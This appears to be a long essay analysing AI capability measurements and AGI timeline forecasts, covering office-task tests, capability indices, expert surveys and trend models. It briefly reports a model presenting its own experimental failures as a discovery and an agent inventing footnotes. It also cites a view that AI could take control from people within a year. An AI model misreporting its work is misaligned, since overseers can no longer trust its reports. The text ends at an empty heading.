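An employer can avoid some of the problems of benchmarks by testing AI on tasks from its own office. Epoch AI did this with work its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics, analyzing data and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models had to find the relevant background and use the same kinds of tools as the staff. Epoch AI then graded the results against a list of what it expects from an employee. A score of 100% means that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model.

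In October 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues warn that the models may have met the easier requirements, so the score doesn't mean two thirds of the work is done. For example, the models could suggest promising research topics but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models, it allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about those models. When asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style, Fable 5.1 put so much into the chart that it was hard to read, although the model had many good examples to follow.

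*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported results for six models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. No model met the standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models reached the level Epoch AI expects from a contractor on one task, analyzing a data center.

No model passed a single task, partly because of how Epoch AI chose the tasks. The October version originally included making a basic chart, but Epoch AI removed that task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt, and now partly automates that step. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that AI can do, models will keep failing all the remaining ones until very late in AI's progress. The share of the original tasks that staff no longer do themselves would be a better measure of progress. The test also comes from one small research organization,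 whose work involves more judgment and less routine than most office jobs.

### One score for many benchmarks

Epoch AI also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one number. Its statistical model assigns each AI a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and predicts that the AI's score on the benchmark will be 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))), where *a* depends on how sharply the benchmark separates strong AIs from weak ones. An AI whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Fitting the model to all the results at once lets Epoch AI compare two AIs that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as results from other AIs link their benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, with GPT-6.2 Astra roughly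 level, though the two were 17 percentage points apart on Epoch AI's own office work.

A model's overall score doesn't show where it is strong or weak. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. When Epoch AI used only software benchmarks, Astra scored 164 and Fable 167.

The index ranks models against each other, and putting people on the same scale is much harder. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried it by applying the index's method to groups of people as if they were models. On technical and scientific benchmarks, the average person scored 0.55, experts in the relevant field 2.54, GPT-5 2.81, a committee of experts 2.97 and the best individuals 4.53. But when the lab included all 38 benchmarks, the average person scored higher than the experts. Researchers had mostly tested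 ordinary people on common-sense questions, which are easy for people but were hard for AI, and the scale measures difficulty by how much AI struggles. Someone who can solve a doctoral chemistry problem can almost certainly also say what happens when a cup tips over, but this doesn't hold for AI. The lab also had only two to four scores for most groups, so even the ranking on technical and scientific benchmarks is rough.

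### Why the results disagree

GPT-6 Astra can finish software tasks that take a person a week, but it succeeds at only about a fifth of freelance projects and none of Epoch AI's office tasks. Task length doesn't explain the gap. If METR's curve applied to freelance work, a model that succeeds at half of 40-hour tasks would succeed at about three-quarters of 11.5-hour projects, the median length in the Remote Labor Index.

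Part of the explanation is the type of work, since many freelance projects involve video, sound or three-dimensional design, and models are worse at these than at code. Epoch AI's February article reports that time horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures. At that ratio, a five-hour time horizon would shrink to between three and eight minutes. The article also describes AI agents trying to copy a finished newsletter from one website to another, which takes a person about two hours. One agent struggled to copy and paste, and another managed the main text but invented the footnotes. Those agents are now many months old, and computer use was improving about as fast as other abilities.

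METR also writes its tasks so that a stranger can do them without asking questions, while most employees rely on things nobody wrote down, such as what the client disliked last time. In the same article, an Epoch AI researcher describes asking Claude Opus 4.5 for a newsletter post, supplying earlier posts as examples and giving about forty comments over two rounds. The result still had so many small faults that the researcher would have preferred to start again. Some of these faults arose because the model didn't know the researcher's preferences, which a colleague would have learned over months of working together.

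Whether answers can be checked automatically probably matters most. A program can score the results of all of METR's original tasks, and developers train models on this kind of work. GPT-6 Astra mistakenly reported a fault in its own experiment as a discovery, and an automatic check would have missed the error because the experiment ran and the report was complete. Graders who read the work do catch such errors, and METR also found that models score much lower when people judge the whole result than when programs check it.

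In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tries to quantify the difference using data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their companies. According to Faisal's summary, the 80% time horizon on real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

The exact ratios are doubtful for two reasons. Naam had no METR measurements for these models and estimated them from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Employees also sometimes ask for things that nobody could do with the information supplied. If a fifth of requests were like that, even a perfect model could succeed at most 80% of the time, and its time horizon at any higher success rate would be zero. Naam considers both objections and still thinks the gap is large. OpenAI itself reported in November that its models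 do worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original ones, which leaves little doubt about the direction of the gap.

### Reliability over many steps

Small errors also add up over a long job. If a system is 99% reliable at each step, its errors are independent, and it never corrects one, it has an 80% chance of completing 22 steps, about a 50% chance of completing 69, and a 37% chance of completing 100.

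A system that can find and repair its mistakes is much more likely to succeed. If it catches half of them, the error rate per step falls to 0.5% and the chance of success rises to 61%. If it catches nine in ten, the chance is about 90%. The system could instead do the whole task several times and keep a correct result. If it makes five independent attempts, each with a 37% chance of success, the chance that at least one is correct is also about 90%.

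Both methods depend on recognizing an error. A system writing a computer program can run tests, so it can make many mistakes along the way and still succeed. For a business plan, it has to rely on its own judgment, and Hong found that models tended to prefer their own output even when a person had done better. The attempts also may not be independent. If the model misunderstands the client's brief, it will probably do so in the same way all five times, so a sixth attempt is unlikely to help. This is a large part of why AI can complete week-long programming tasks and still fail at a few hours of office work.

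Jobs where failures do more harm need more reliable models. A programmer can use a model that succeeds half the time if checking the code takes a minute, but running a payroll requires much higher reliability. METR doesn't report time horizons for 99% success because it would need many more tasks, and a few faulty ones would spoil the result. If METR's fitted curve held at that level, a model with a 50% time horizon of 40 hours would reach 99% success only on tasks that take a person up to about 12 minutes.

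### Do abilities rise smoothly or in jumps?

Matthias Mertens, Neil Thompson and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) examined thousands of real tasks from across the American economy to find out whether AI is improving a little at everything or suddenly mastering one occupation after another. HyperAI's *AI may overtake human workers sooner than thought* (2026) reports that they found a steady, broad rise rather than "crashing waves", and that advances are therefore generally visible beforehand. Gradual improvement would give workers and governments more time to prepare than sudden jumps would.

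This is compatible with time horizons that double every few months because METR's curve is shallow. With the value of *k* used above, one doubling of the time horizon raises the success rate on tasks of the old length from 50% to about 65%. Reaching 92% takes four doublings, or a little over a year at 3.6 months per doubling. If the curve were much steeper, with a *k* of 3, one doubling would raise the success rate from 50% to 89%, and AI would master whole groups of tasks within months.

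AI's overall success rate across many tasks can rise steadily even if it masters each task abruptly, as long as it does so at different times. The people who do any one of those tasks would then get little warning. At Epoch AI, making a basic chart went from staff work to partly automated work once a single model could do it reliably. Scores on the Remote Labor Index can also jump, because a project counts only if the result is good enough for a client. The best published score rose from about 21% to 41.3% with the release of one model. The MIT result from April 2026 is good evidence against a sudden change across the whole economy, but it is much less reassuring for someone whose job consists mainly of one kind of task.

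## What experts and forecasters predict when asked

Test results show what AI can do now, but predicting when it will match people at cognitive work requires judging how fast the remaining gaps will close. Researchers have been asking experts to make that judgment since at least 2009, and the answers range from next year to the next century. Much of this spread reflects real disagreement about AI, but a surprising amount comes from how the researchers worded the question and whom they asked.

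### What 2,778 AI researchers expected in 2023

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues invited about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI research venues to take a survey, and 2,778 did. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Grace (2025) explains in *FAQ* that a vague invitation gives people with strong opinions about AI risk no special reason to answer. The team also paid respondents, typically $50, to attract people less interested in the subject.

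Taken together, respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For full automation of labor, the corresponding years were 2037 and 2116. When the team asked the same questions in the summer of 2022, the 50% dates were 2060 for HLMI and 2164 for full automation. The HLMI date had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, but it then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

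The 2047 date is an average of answers that vary widely, so few respondents would have named it themselves. Adamczewski (2024) went back to the raw data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Of the researchers asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing, about 15% said within seven years and about 15% said fifty years or more. Respondents don't seem to know how much they disagree, since only 10% thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist.

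The researchers gave these answers more than three years ago, when they also expected AI to need another 27 years to solve a Millennium Prize problem. Grace mentions a further round in 2024, with results "coming soon", but AI Impacts, which runs the survey, doesn't appear to have published them.

### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

The respondents put full automation of labor 69 years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. The researchers assigned the questions at random, so the gap can't come from asking more optimistic people about tasks than about jobs. The gap exceeded 60 years in all three published rounds, so it isn't a fluke. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the 2016 respondents put full automation 122 years away.

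Adamczewski's tables show the same gap however the researchers asked for the forecast. These are the median answers:

| Question | HLMI (every task) | Full automation (every job) |
|---|---|---|
| Years until the chance is 10% | 5 | 40 |
| Years until the chance is 50% | 20 | 70 |
| Years until the chance is 90% | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
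| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (jobs) | 50% | 10% |

Grace and colleagues list several possible reasons for the gap besides confusion between feasibility and adoption. One is that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so people asked about full automation may have allowed for a catastrophe. But this can't explain much of the gap. For disruption alone to lower the probability within 20 years from 30% for HLMI to 2% for full automation, respondents would have to think there was only a 7% chance of avoiding it (0.02 / 0.30), and hardly any AI researchers can believe that.

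People may also think of robots when asked about jobs and of software when asked about tasks. Before estimating when full automation would arrive, however, respondents had to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. The largest group of answers was computer and mathematical work, ahead of science and health care, and automating a mathematician's work doesn't require dexterous robots.

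That exercise may be a large part of the explanation. Respondents also had to estimate when AI could do the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Thinking about surgeons, and then about the hardest job to automate, brings many reasons for delay to mind. The phrase "every task" doesn't bring any particular task to mind, so people can easily answer from a general feeling about how fast AI is improving. It isn't clear which answer deserves more trust. Concrete examples usually help people forecast, but dwelling on the hardest one could make them too pessimistic.

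The word "every" probably adds decades to both dates. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do 90% of paid human tasks within 25 years, and a 50% chance of being able to do 99% within 50. By these estimates, going from 90% to 99% would take another 25 years.

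Adamczewski treats the two questions as one and pools the answers with equal weight. He gets a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. But the 2073 date matches the views of few respondents, since their estimates of the chance of full automation by 2080 and by 2100 cluster near 0% and near 100%. Adamczewski also found seven papers that cited a date from the survey. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both, so readers mostly see the earlier date.

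### The expert panel of spring 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is a better guide to cognitive AGI, because its definition excludes physical work and its answers date from April and May 2026. The experts gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100, and their median date if it does is 2050. Without that condition, the median is around 2057. An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8), which is halfway between the experts' conditional figures of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with a conditional median of 2047.

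This conversion multiplies one median by another, which can give the wrong answer. Suppose three experts give AGI a 100%, 80% and 20% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 50%, 10% and 90% chance of arriving by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each expert's own two numbers gives chances of 50%, 8% and 18% for 2050, with a median of 18%. The error is small if the experts who are surest that AGI will come also expect it soonest, which seems likely.

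The forecasts also depend on the wording of the question, which asks when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. A system that meets the definition might take years to convince them, especially if its abilities are as uneven as those of today's systems. The remaining 20% therefore covers the chance that AGI never comes, that it comes after 2100, or that it exists by then without most of the panel agreeing that it does. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's account also describes the threshold as beating top human performance, which is harder than beating the 90th-percentile professional. Panelists who had the harder test in mind would give later dates.

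The panel might well give earlier dates now. In the same round, the median expert expected models to reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2030, and METR's November results suggest that models may already be close. Opinion was already moving in this direction before November. In summer 2025, superforecasters most often thought AI's impact by 2040 would most likely be that of a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Nine months later, they most often chose "technology of the century", such as electricity.

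A single median also doesn't show how much the experts disagree. According to the panel's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), about half of the variation in its forecasts comes from disagreement between experts.

### Metaculus and its model car

Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to submit one. Grace and colleagues report that its median forecast for the arrival of AGI moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026), an essay on a personal website, reports that in early 2026 the Metaculus forecasts were February 2028 for "weakly general" AI and July 2033 for general AI.

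The rules for deciding these questions are quite peculiar. To count as weakly general, a single system has to:

- pass a fairly easy version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person;
- score at least 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to;
- do as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a college entrance exam;
- explore all 24 rooms of the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

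The question about general AI requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, score well on exam and programming questions, and have a robot assemble a detailed model car from the car's instructions.

The 2033 date is hard to compare with the panel's because its tests include building a model car. A system that could do every office job would not count if it failed to build the car. A system could also pass all of the tests and still be unable to run a café, so the date could be too late or too early for AGI.

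### What some prominent people expect

Patel (2026) interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind in November for *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects progress to speed up so much after that that current weaknesses, such as the amount of data models need, will soon disappear. He also expects superintelligence in 2027.

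Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040. He says this is mainly because he doubts there will be a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems keep making AI research more efficient without more chips or much new data, and make perhaps ten years of progress in six months. He gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. For 2027, Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game sold on the online store Steam and make robots fold laundry at roughly human speed.

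Paul Christiano's view is closer to Kokotajlo's. He thinks AI systems could take control from people within 6 to 12 months. Erdil says his main disagreement with Christiano is also about the software-only singularity. But Christiano is warning about what could happen, not giving a median forecast, so his view doesn't directly contradict Erdil's median forecast of 2040.

Patel's forecast became much shorter during 2026. Early in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, in the essay about AI and mathematics, Patel expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

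Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, guessed at a company event in May 2025 that AGI would arrive "just after" 2030. That was before the mathematical results of 2026. His definition of AGI is also more demanding than most people's. One test he suggests is whether an AI that knew only the physics of 1911 could come up with general relativity, as Einstein had by 1915. Ord makes a similar point, that opening a new field is harder than proving a theorem.

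Gary Marcus is probably the best-known skeptic. At the end of 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, that AI would not manage eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. AI has made great progress on the last task, but Marcus still emphasizes how much the Riemann proof depended on a human mathematician.

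Forecasters who regularly publish dates have moved them both earlier and later. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares such forecasts from 2023 to April 2026. Most people moved their dates earlier until the beginning of 2025. Several, including Kokotajlo, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the Metaculus community, then moved them later. Everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

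The post adds that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the next change in their own forecasts. Someone who feels sure that next month's news will make AGI seem closer should move their predicted date now. But these forecasters read each other's work and react to the same new models, so their revisions provide much less evidence than a dozen independent ones would.

### What divides people who mean the same thing

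Sarma and colleagues write that people with similar training who work in the same organization and have the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines. Kokotajlo and Erdil are a good example because they know each other's arguments so well. Patel had expected a debate but found that they agreed on much more than he had anticipated.

Forecasters' median dates make their disagreement look larger than it is. In an invented example, two forecasters agree that a software-only singularity would bring full automation before 2029, and that without one, the chance of full automation by 2040 is 37.5%. If one gives the singularity a 20% chance, the total chance by 2040 is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375, or 50%, so that forecaster's median is 2040. If the other gives it a 55% chance, the median falls before 2029. Their medians are more than a decade apart because they disagree by 35 percentage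 points about one probability.

Patel and Marcus differ mainly over how to interpret the same events. AI's sudden success in mathematics convinced Patel that AI would next succeed at AI research. That follows only if AI research is similar enough to mathematics, where a program can grade each attempt. Marcus focuses on what the AI needed a person to do, and expects it to keep needing people for that. Seeing AI prove another famous theorem probably wouldn't change either of their minds, but evidence about which experiments AI can choose and interpret without help would bear on both views.

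Forecasters can also agree on a date for different reasons. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes panelists who agree on the direction of a forecast but disagree deeply about the reasons. For example, two people might both choose 2050, one because of a shortage of electricity and the other because present methods need a new idea. Cheap power would then change only the first forecast.

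### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

People who volunteer to forecast AI tend to expect a lot from it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 forecasters recruited mainly through X and a newsletter. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, HLMI in that survey covered only cognitive tasks. This accounts for part of the difference from 2047, but 2030 is also 20 years earlier than the expert panel's conditional median, which also covers cognitive work.

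Older surveys had the same problem. A well-known survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had 170 respondents. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that 72 of them came from a conference on AGI and only 29 were among the hundred most cited authors in AI. In the 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, people at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than those at general AI conferences, and were more certain of them.

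Grace and colleagues largely avoided this bias by writing to everyone they could reach. Only 7.6% of their respondents had thought extensively about when AI might become smarter than people. The bias they did find probably makes their date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) slightly too late, because researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond, and those who did respond expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others.

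Surveying a broad sample also has a drawback, because most experts haven't thought much about AGI, according to the AI Futures Project, which argues that there is nothing close to an expert consensus. The people who have thought carefully about it are a largely self-selected group. Superforecasters are a useful check because few have careers that depend on AI, and on the institute's panel they expected AGI slightly sooner than the experts did.

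Financial interest is harder to separate from knowledge. *The AI expectations gap*, which Anthropic published on October 16, 2026, compares the company's staff with the American public. Of the employees who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mainly over how fast it would improve. Employees see new models before anyone else and may know more. But many of them own shares in the company, and some presumably joined because they already believed that AI would soon be very powerful. The survey can't show which of these explains the gap. It also isn't a survey about AGI, since a system that can't run an office could still make a great discovery.

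Todd found that the heads of AI companies had recently been only a little too optimistic, while superforecasters had expected much slower progress than occurred. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* argues that the company leaders' forecasts should still count for little, because they have such strong incentives to promise rapid progress. It is sensible to be suspicious of a forecast that helps to raise money, but financial interest doesn't predict individual views very well. Erdil works for one of the largest AI companies and expects full automation in 2040, while Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and expects superintelligence next year. People outside the companies also have reputations to protect. Kokotajlo is famous for *AI 2027* and Marcus for criticizing the industry, so either would find it embarrassing to change his mind.

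## Forecasts built from trends and models

Some forecasters calculate a date from trends instead of asking people for one. They pick a quantity that has grown steadily, decide what level it must reach before AI can do the work in question, and estimate when it will get there. Anyone can check the arithmetic and substitute different assumptions. But the choice of level and the expectation that the trend will last are both judgments, so these forecasts depend on opinion more than they appear to.

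### The brain as a yardstick

The oldest method uses the human brain's computing power as the threshold. According to the AI Futures Project, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated in 1988 how many operations a second the brain performs and predicted human-level AI by 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040.

Ajeya Cotra published a more careful version in 2020. A network as large as a brain is useless until it is trained, so Cotra estimated the compute needed to train one, not just to run it. Cotra also allowed for better methods, since a method that needs half the compute for the same result has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. Cotra's median estimate was 2050 for AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

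Tom Davidson then added the effect of AI doing part of the research and got a date of 2040. Compute and methods improved faster than he had expected, and with newer data the same model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. The AI Futures Project now considers trends in what AI can do better evidence than comparisons with the brain.

### From three hours to a year

The trend that forecasters use most is the time horizon. In May 2026 the best 80% time horizon was about 3.1 hours. Suppose that AI could replace a company's programmers once it completed year-long tasks (2,000 working hours) 80% of the time. The date then follows in three steps:

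1. The time horizon has to grow by a factor of 2,000 / 3.1, or about 645.
2. That is 9.3 doublings, because log₂ 645 ≈ 9.3.
3. At four months per doubling, roughly the pace since 2024, this takes 37 months and ends in mid-2029. At seven months, the average from 2019 to early 2025, it takes 65 months and ends in late 2031.

The table repeats the calculation for other requirements. In the last column, the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, though the 10% figure is invented.

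| Required time horizon | Doublings | Four months each | Seven months each | Getting faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month (167 hours) | 5.8 | April 2028 | September 2029 | November 2027 |
| 1 year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | June 2029 | October 2031 | June 2028 |
| 3 years (6,000 hours) | 10.9 | End of 2029 | September 2032 | August 2028 |
| 125 years (250,000 hours) | 16.3 | October 2031 | November 2035 | Early 2029 |

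Tripling the requirement from one year to three delays the forecast date by only six months at the faster pace and eleven at the slower one. But forecasters disagree about the requirement by much more than a factor of three. In December 2025, Eli Lifland put the requirement for an Automated Coder at 125 years, the figure in the bottom row, while Daniel Kokotajlo put it at three.

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the required time horizon has little effect on the forecast date. Doublings that take 4 months, 3.6 months, 3.24 months and so on total less than 40 months, however many there are. The time horizon would therefore become infinite in September 2029, and even a requirement of a million years would be met by then.

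The forecast date also depends on the starting point. If Naam is right that the time horizon on real work at OpenAI is 33 times shorter than METR's chart implies, the date is five doublings later, or 20 months at four months per doubling. The delay could be longer, because Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the chart implies.

### How the AI Futures model works

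Extending this trend assumes that companies will keep adding chips and staff at the present rate, and that AI won't speed up the research. The AI Futures Project built its model to avoid both assumptions. The model's central quantity is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. If a company uses ten times as much training compute as before, and its new methods need only a fifth as much to get the same result, its effective compute has grown fiftyfold.

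The model simulates a leading AI company over time by going around a loop:

1. Human and AI programmers write the code for experiments. Together with the compute available for experiments, this determines how many the company can run.
2. Research taste determines how much the company learns from each experiment. The group uses this term for skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and interpreting the results.
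3. The number of experiments multiplied by research taste gives research effort, which raises software efficiency.
4. Higher software efficiency and more training compute produce a more capable AI, which is better at both coding and research taste, and the loop starts again.

The third step uses the equation

d*S*/d*t* = *S*^(1 − *β*) × *R*,

where *S* is software efficiency, *R* is research effort and *β* reflects how quickly new improvements get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *S* gives a growth rate of *R* / *S*^*β*. With an invented *β* of 0.5, a company whose software has become four times as efficient needs twice the research effort to keep improving it at the same percentage rate. AI has to supply that extra effort, and more, for progress to accelerate.

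AI's research taste has little effect at first because AI replaces only the weakest researchers. As its taste improves, AI overtakes more researchers, and the average taste of everyone still doing research rises faster. Training delays this feedback a little because a company has to train a new model before it benefits from better methods. Lifland and colleagues added this delay to the simulations in August 2026, which made very fast progress less likely.

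The original model used time horizons only to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would take. The group chose a time horizon for that milestone and extended the trend to find the effective compute at which AI would reach it. After that milestone, research taste matters most, because a company with unlimited programmers still has limited compute for experiments. AI becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher when its research taste matches that of the best human researcher. The model then estimates AI's skill at every other kind of cognitive work from its skill at AI research, a conversion the group admits is very rough.

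### What the group measures and what it guesses

According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the AI Futures model has 33 parameters. The AI Futures Project says data support only some of them and calls the rest "intuitive guesses".

The time horizons of released models and the past growth of compute are measured, but forecasters still need judgment to estimate how fast the trend is moving now. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that Kokotajlo had changed his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland had changed his from 5.5 to 4.5.

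Nobody can directly measure how fast AI's research taste will improve, so the group looked at how quickly AI had moved from the bottom to the top of the human range in other skills and assumed that taste would improve at a similar rate. The time horizon of an Automated Coder and the amount by which doublings speed up are guesses.

Authors also adjust the results by hand. With Lifland's settings in December 2025, the model gave a median of late 2030 for an Automated Coder. Lifland moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and for a shortage of training data, which the model leaves out. The correction is sensible, but it means the published date was based partly on intuition.

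### The argument over infinite time horizons

The guess about faster doublings has a particularly large effect. According to METR's note, changing it alone can move the Automated Coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049. In December 2025, Kokotajlo found that assuming a constant doubling time would delay his date by about five years, to 2034. With a constant doubling time of four months, the recent pace, his date was 2030.

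The group's reason for expecting faster doublings is that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, and its time horizon will then be infinite. A toy model helps to make sense of this. Suppose a person and an AI work on the same task. The AI starts with a lead because it knows so much, but the person gains more with each further hour. If their performance after *t* hours is *h*₀ + *ht* for the person and *a*₀ + *at* for the AI, the person catches up when

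*t* = (*a*₀ − *h*₀) / (*h* − *a*).

Suppose an AI starts 10 points ahead of a person who gains 1 point an hour. If the AI gains 0.9 points an hour, it stays ahead for 100 hours, and if it gains 0.99, it stays ahead for 1,000. If it gains 1 point an hour, the person never catches up, so the last improvement of 0.01 points an hour takes the time horizon from 1,000 hours to infinity.

A physicist who discussed this with the AI Futures Project called such growth "unphysical", arguing that any real machine is finite and so must have a finite time horizon. Each extra hour a model spends on a problem also improves its performance less than the last. And AI wouldn't need an infinite time horizon to be superhuman. If a software engineer works for 40 years and spends a quarter of that time on engineering, they could complete at most ten years of engineering work.

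The physicist is right that the straight lines are unrealistic. But the toy model gives a good reason to expect the trend to bend upward at some point, since hours of human work are an awkward unit once AI works nearly as well as people do. A forecast depends on when the bend will start, which the model doesn't show. Kokotajlo himself doubted that the faster growth since 2024 was the start of the bend. Progress on other benchmarks had sped up too, and a likelier cause was that companies had greatly increased reinforcement learning, which they can't keep doing at the same rate.

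### Replacing the time horizon with coding speed

By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues had begun to use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. This gave them a better answer to the complaint that nobody knows which time horizon to require. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so they track the uplift minus 1 and assume it doubles at a steady rate.

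Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a forecast of May 2028.

This method is much less sensitive to the threshold. The full model's median for an Automated Coder is an uplift of 32, and using that instead of 20 delays the date by only about four months. But the present uplift is uncertain. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to join a study where they might have to do some of the work without it. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in April. Starting from 1.2 would move the date to May 2029, and starting from 4 would move it to September 2027.

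The doubling time is also a compromise. Answers to Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, a doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because one of the models in the surveys was unusually good for its date. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for researchers who thought progress was slower. If employees always exaggerate to the same degree, their answers can still show how fast the uplift is growing, though not how large it is.

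The group also tried extrapolating AI companies' revenue. A simple version from December 2025 started with revenue of $20 billion a year and assumed it would grow 4.1-fold annually. On that trend, revenue would reach $100 trillion, close to the output of the world economy, around the end of 2031. In August, time horizons, coding uplift and revenue all gave similar dates for an Automated Coder, which the group found somewhat encouraging. The same people chose the threshold for each method, however, which makes the agreement weaker evidence.

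### How the dates moved

In *AI 2027*, the scenario that the group published in April 2025, AI automates coding in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that the median had moved to 2028 by publication, and that changing the story would have been "annoying". The medians since then are for an Automated Coder:

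| Published | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The first row isn't strictly comparable because Kokotajlo's date there is for the intelligence explosion, and Lifland's is for a "superhuman coder", which is similar to an Automated Coder.

In December 2025 the group moved its dates later, mainly because it had improved its model, not because of disappointing news about AI. With Lifland's median settings, the date for a superhuman coder moved by five years, from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those years came from a lower estimate of how much automation helps before AI can do all the coding. The old model had assumed that software progress never got harder, and a bug had exaggerated how much early AI would help. Limited compute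 for experiments, slower growth in compute and staff, and new estimates of other parameters each added about a year.

Kokotajlo wrote at the time that the new model conflicted with his intuition that events would unfold as in *AI 2027*, but a year or two later. He mostly went with the model. In April, the dates moved earlier because time horizons were growing faster than he and Lifland had expected, and because Kokotajlo lowered the time horizon he required.

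In August 2026 Lifland gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 90% chance that it would arrive by October 2070. Brendan Halstead, the third author, gave a median date of January 2029. All three forecasts assumed that companies would move as fast as they technically could.

Press reports in October 2026 gave 2034 as the group's date, but that came from a January forecast the group had already revised twice. On November 10 the group revised its forecasts again. Lifland and colleagues now all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development, and they gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028. In August even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, had given a Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

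### Where the 1.7 comes from

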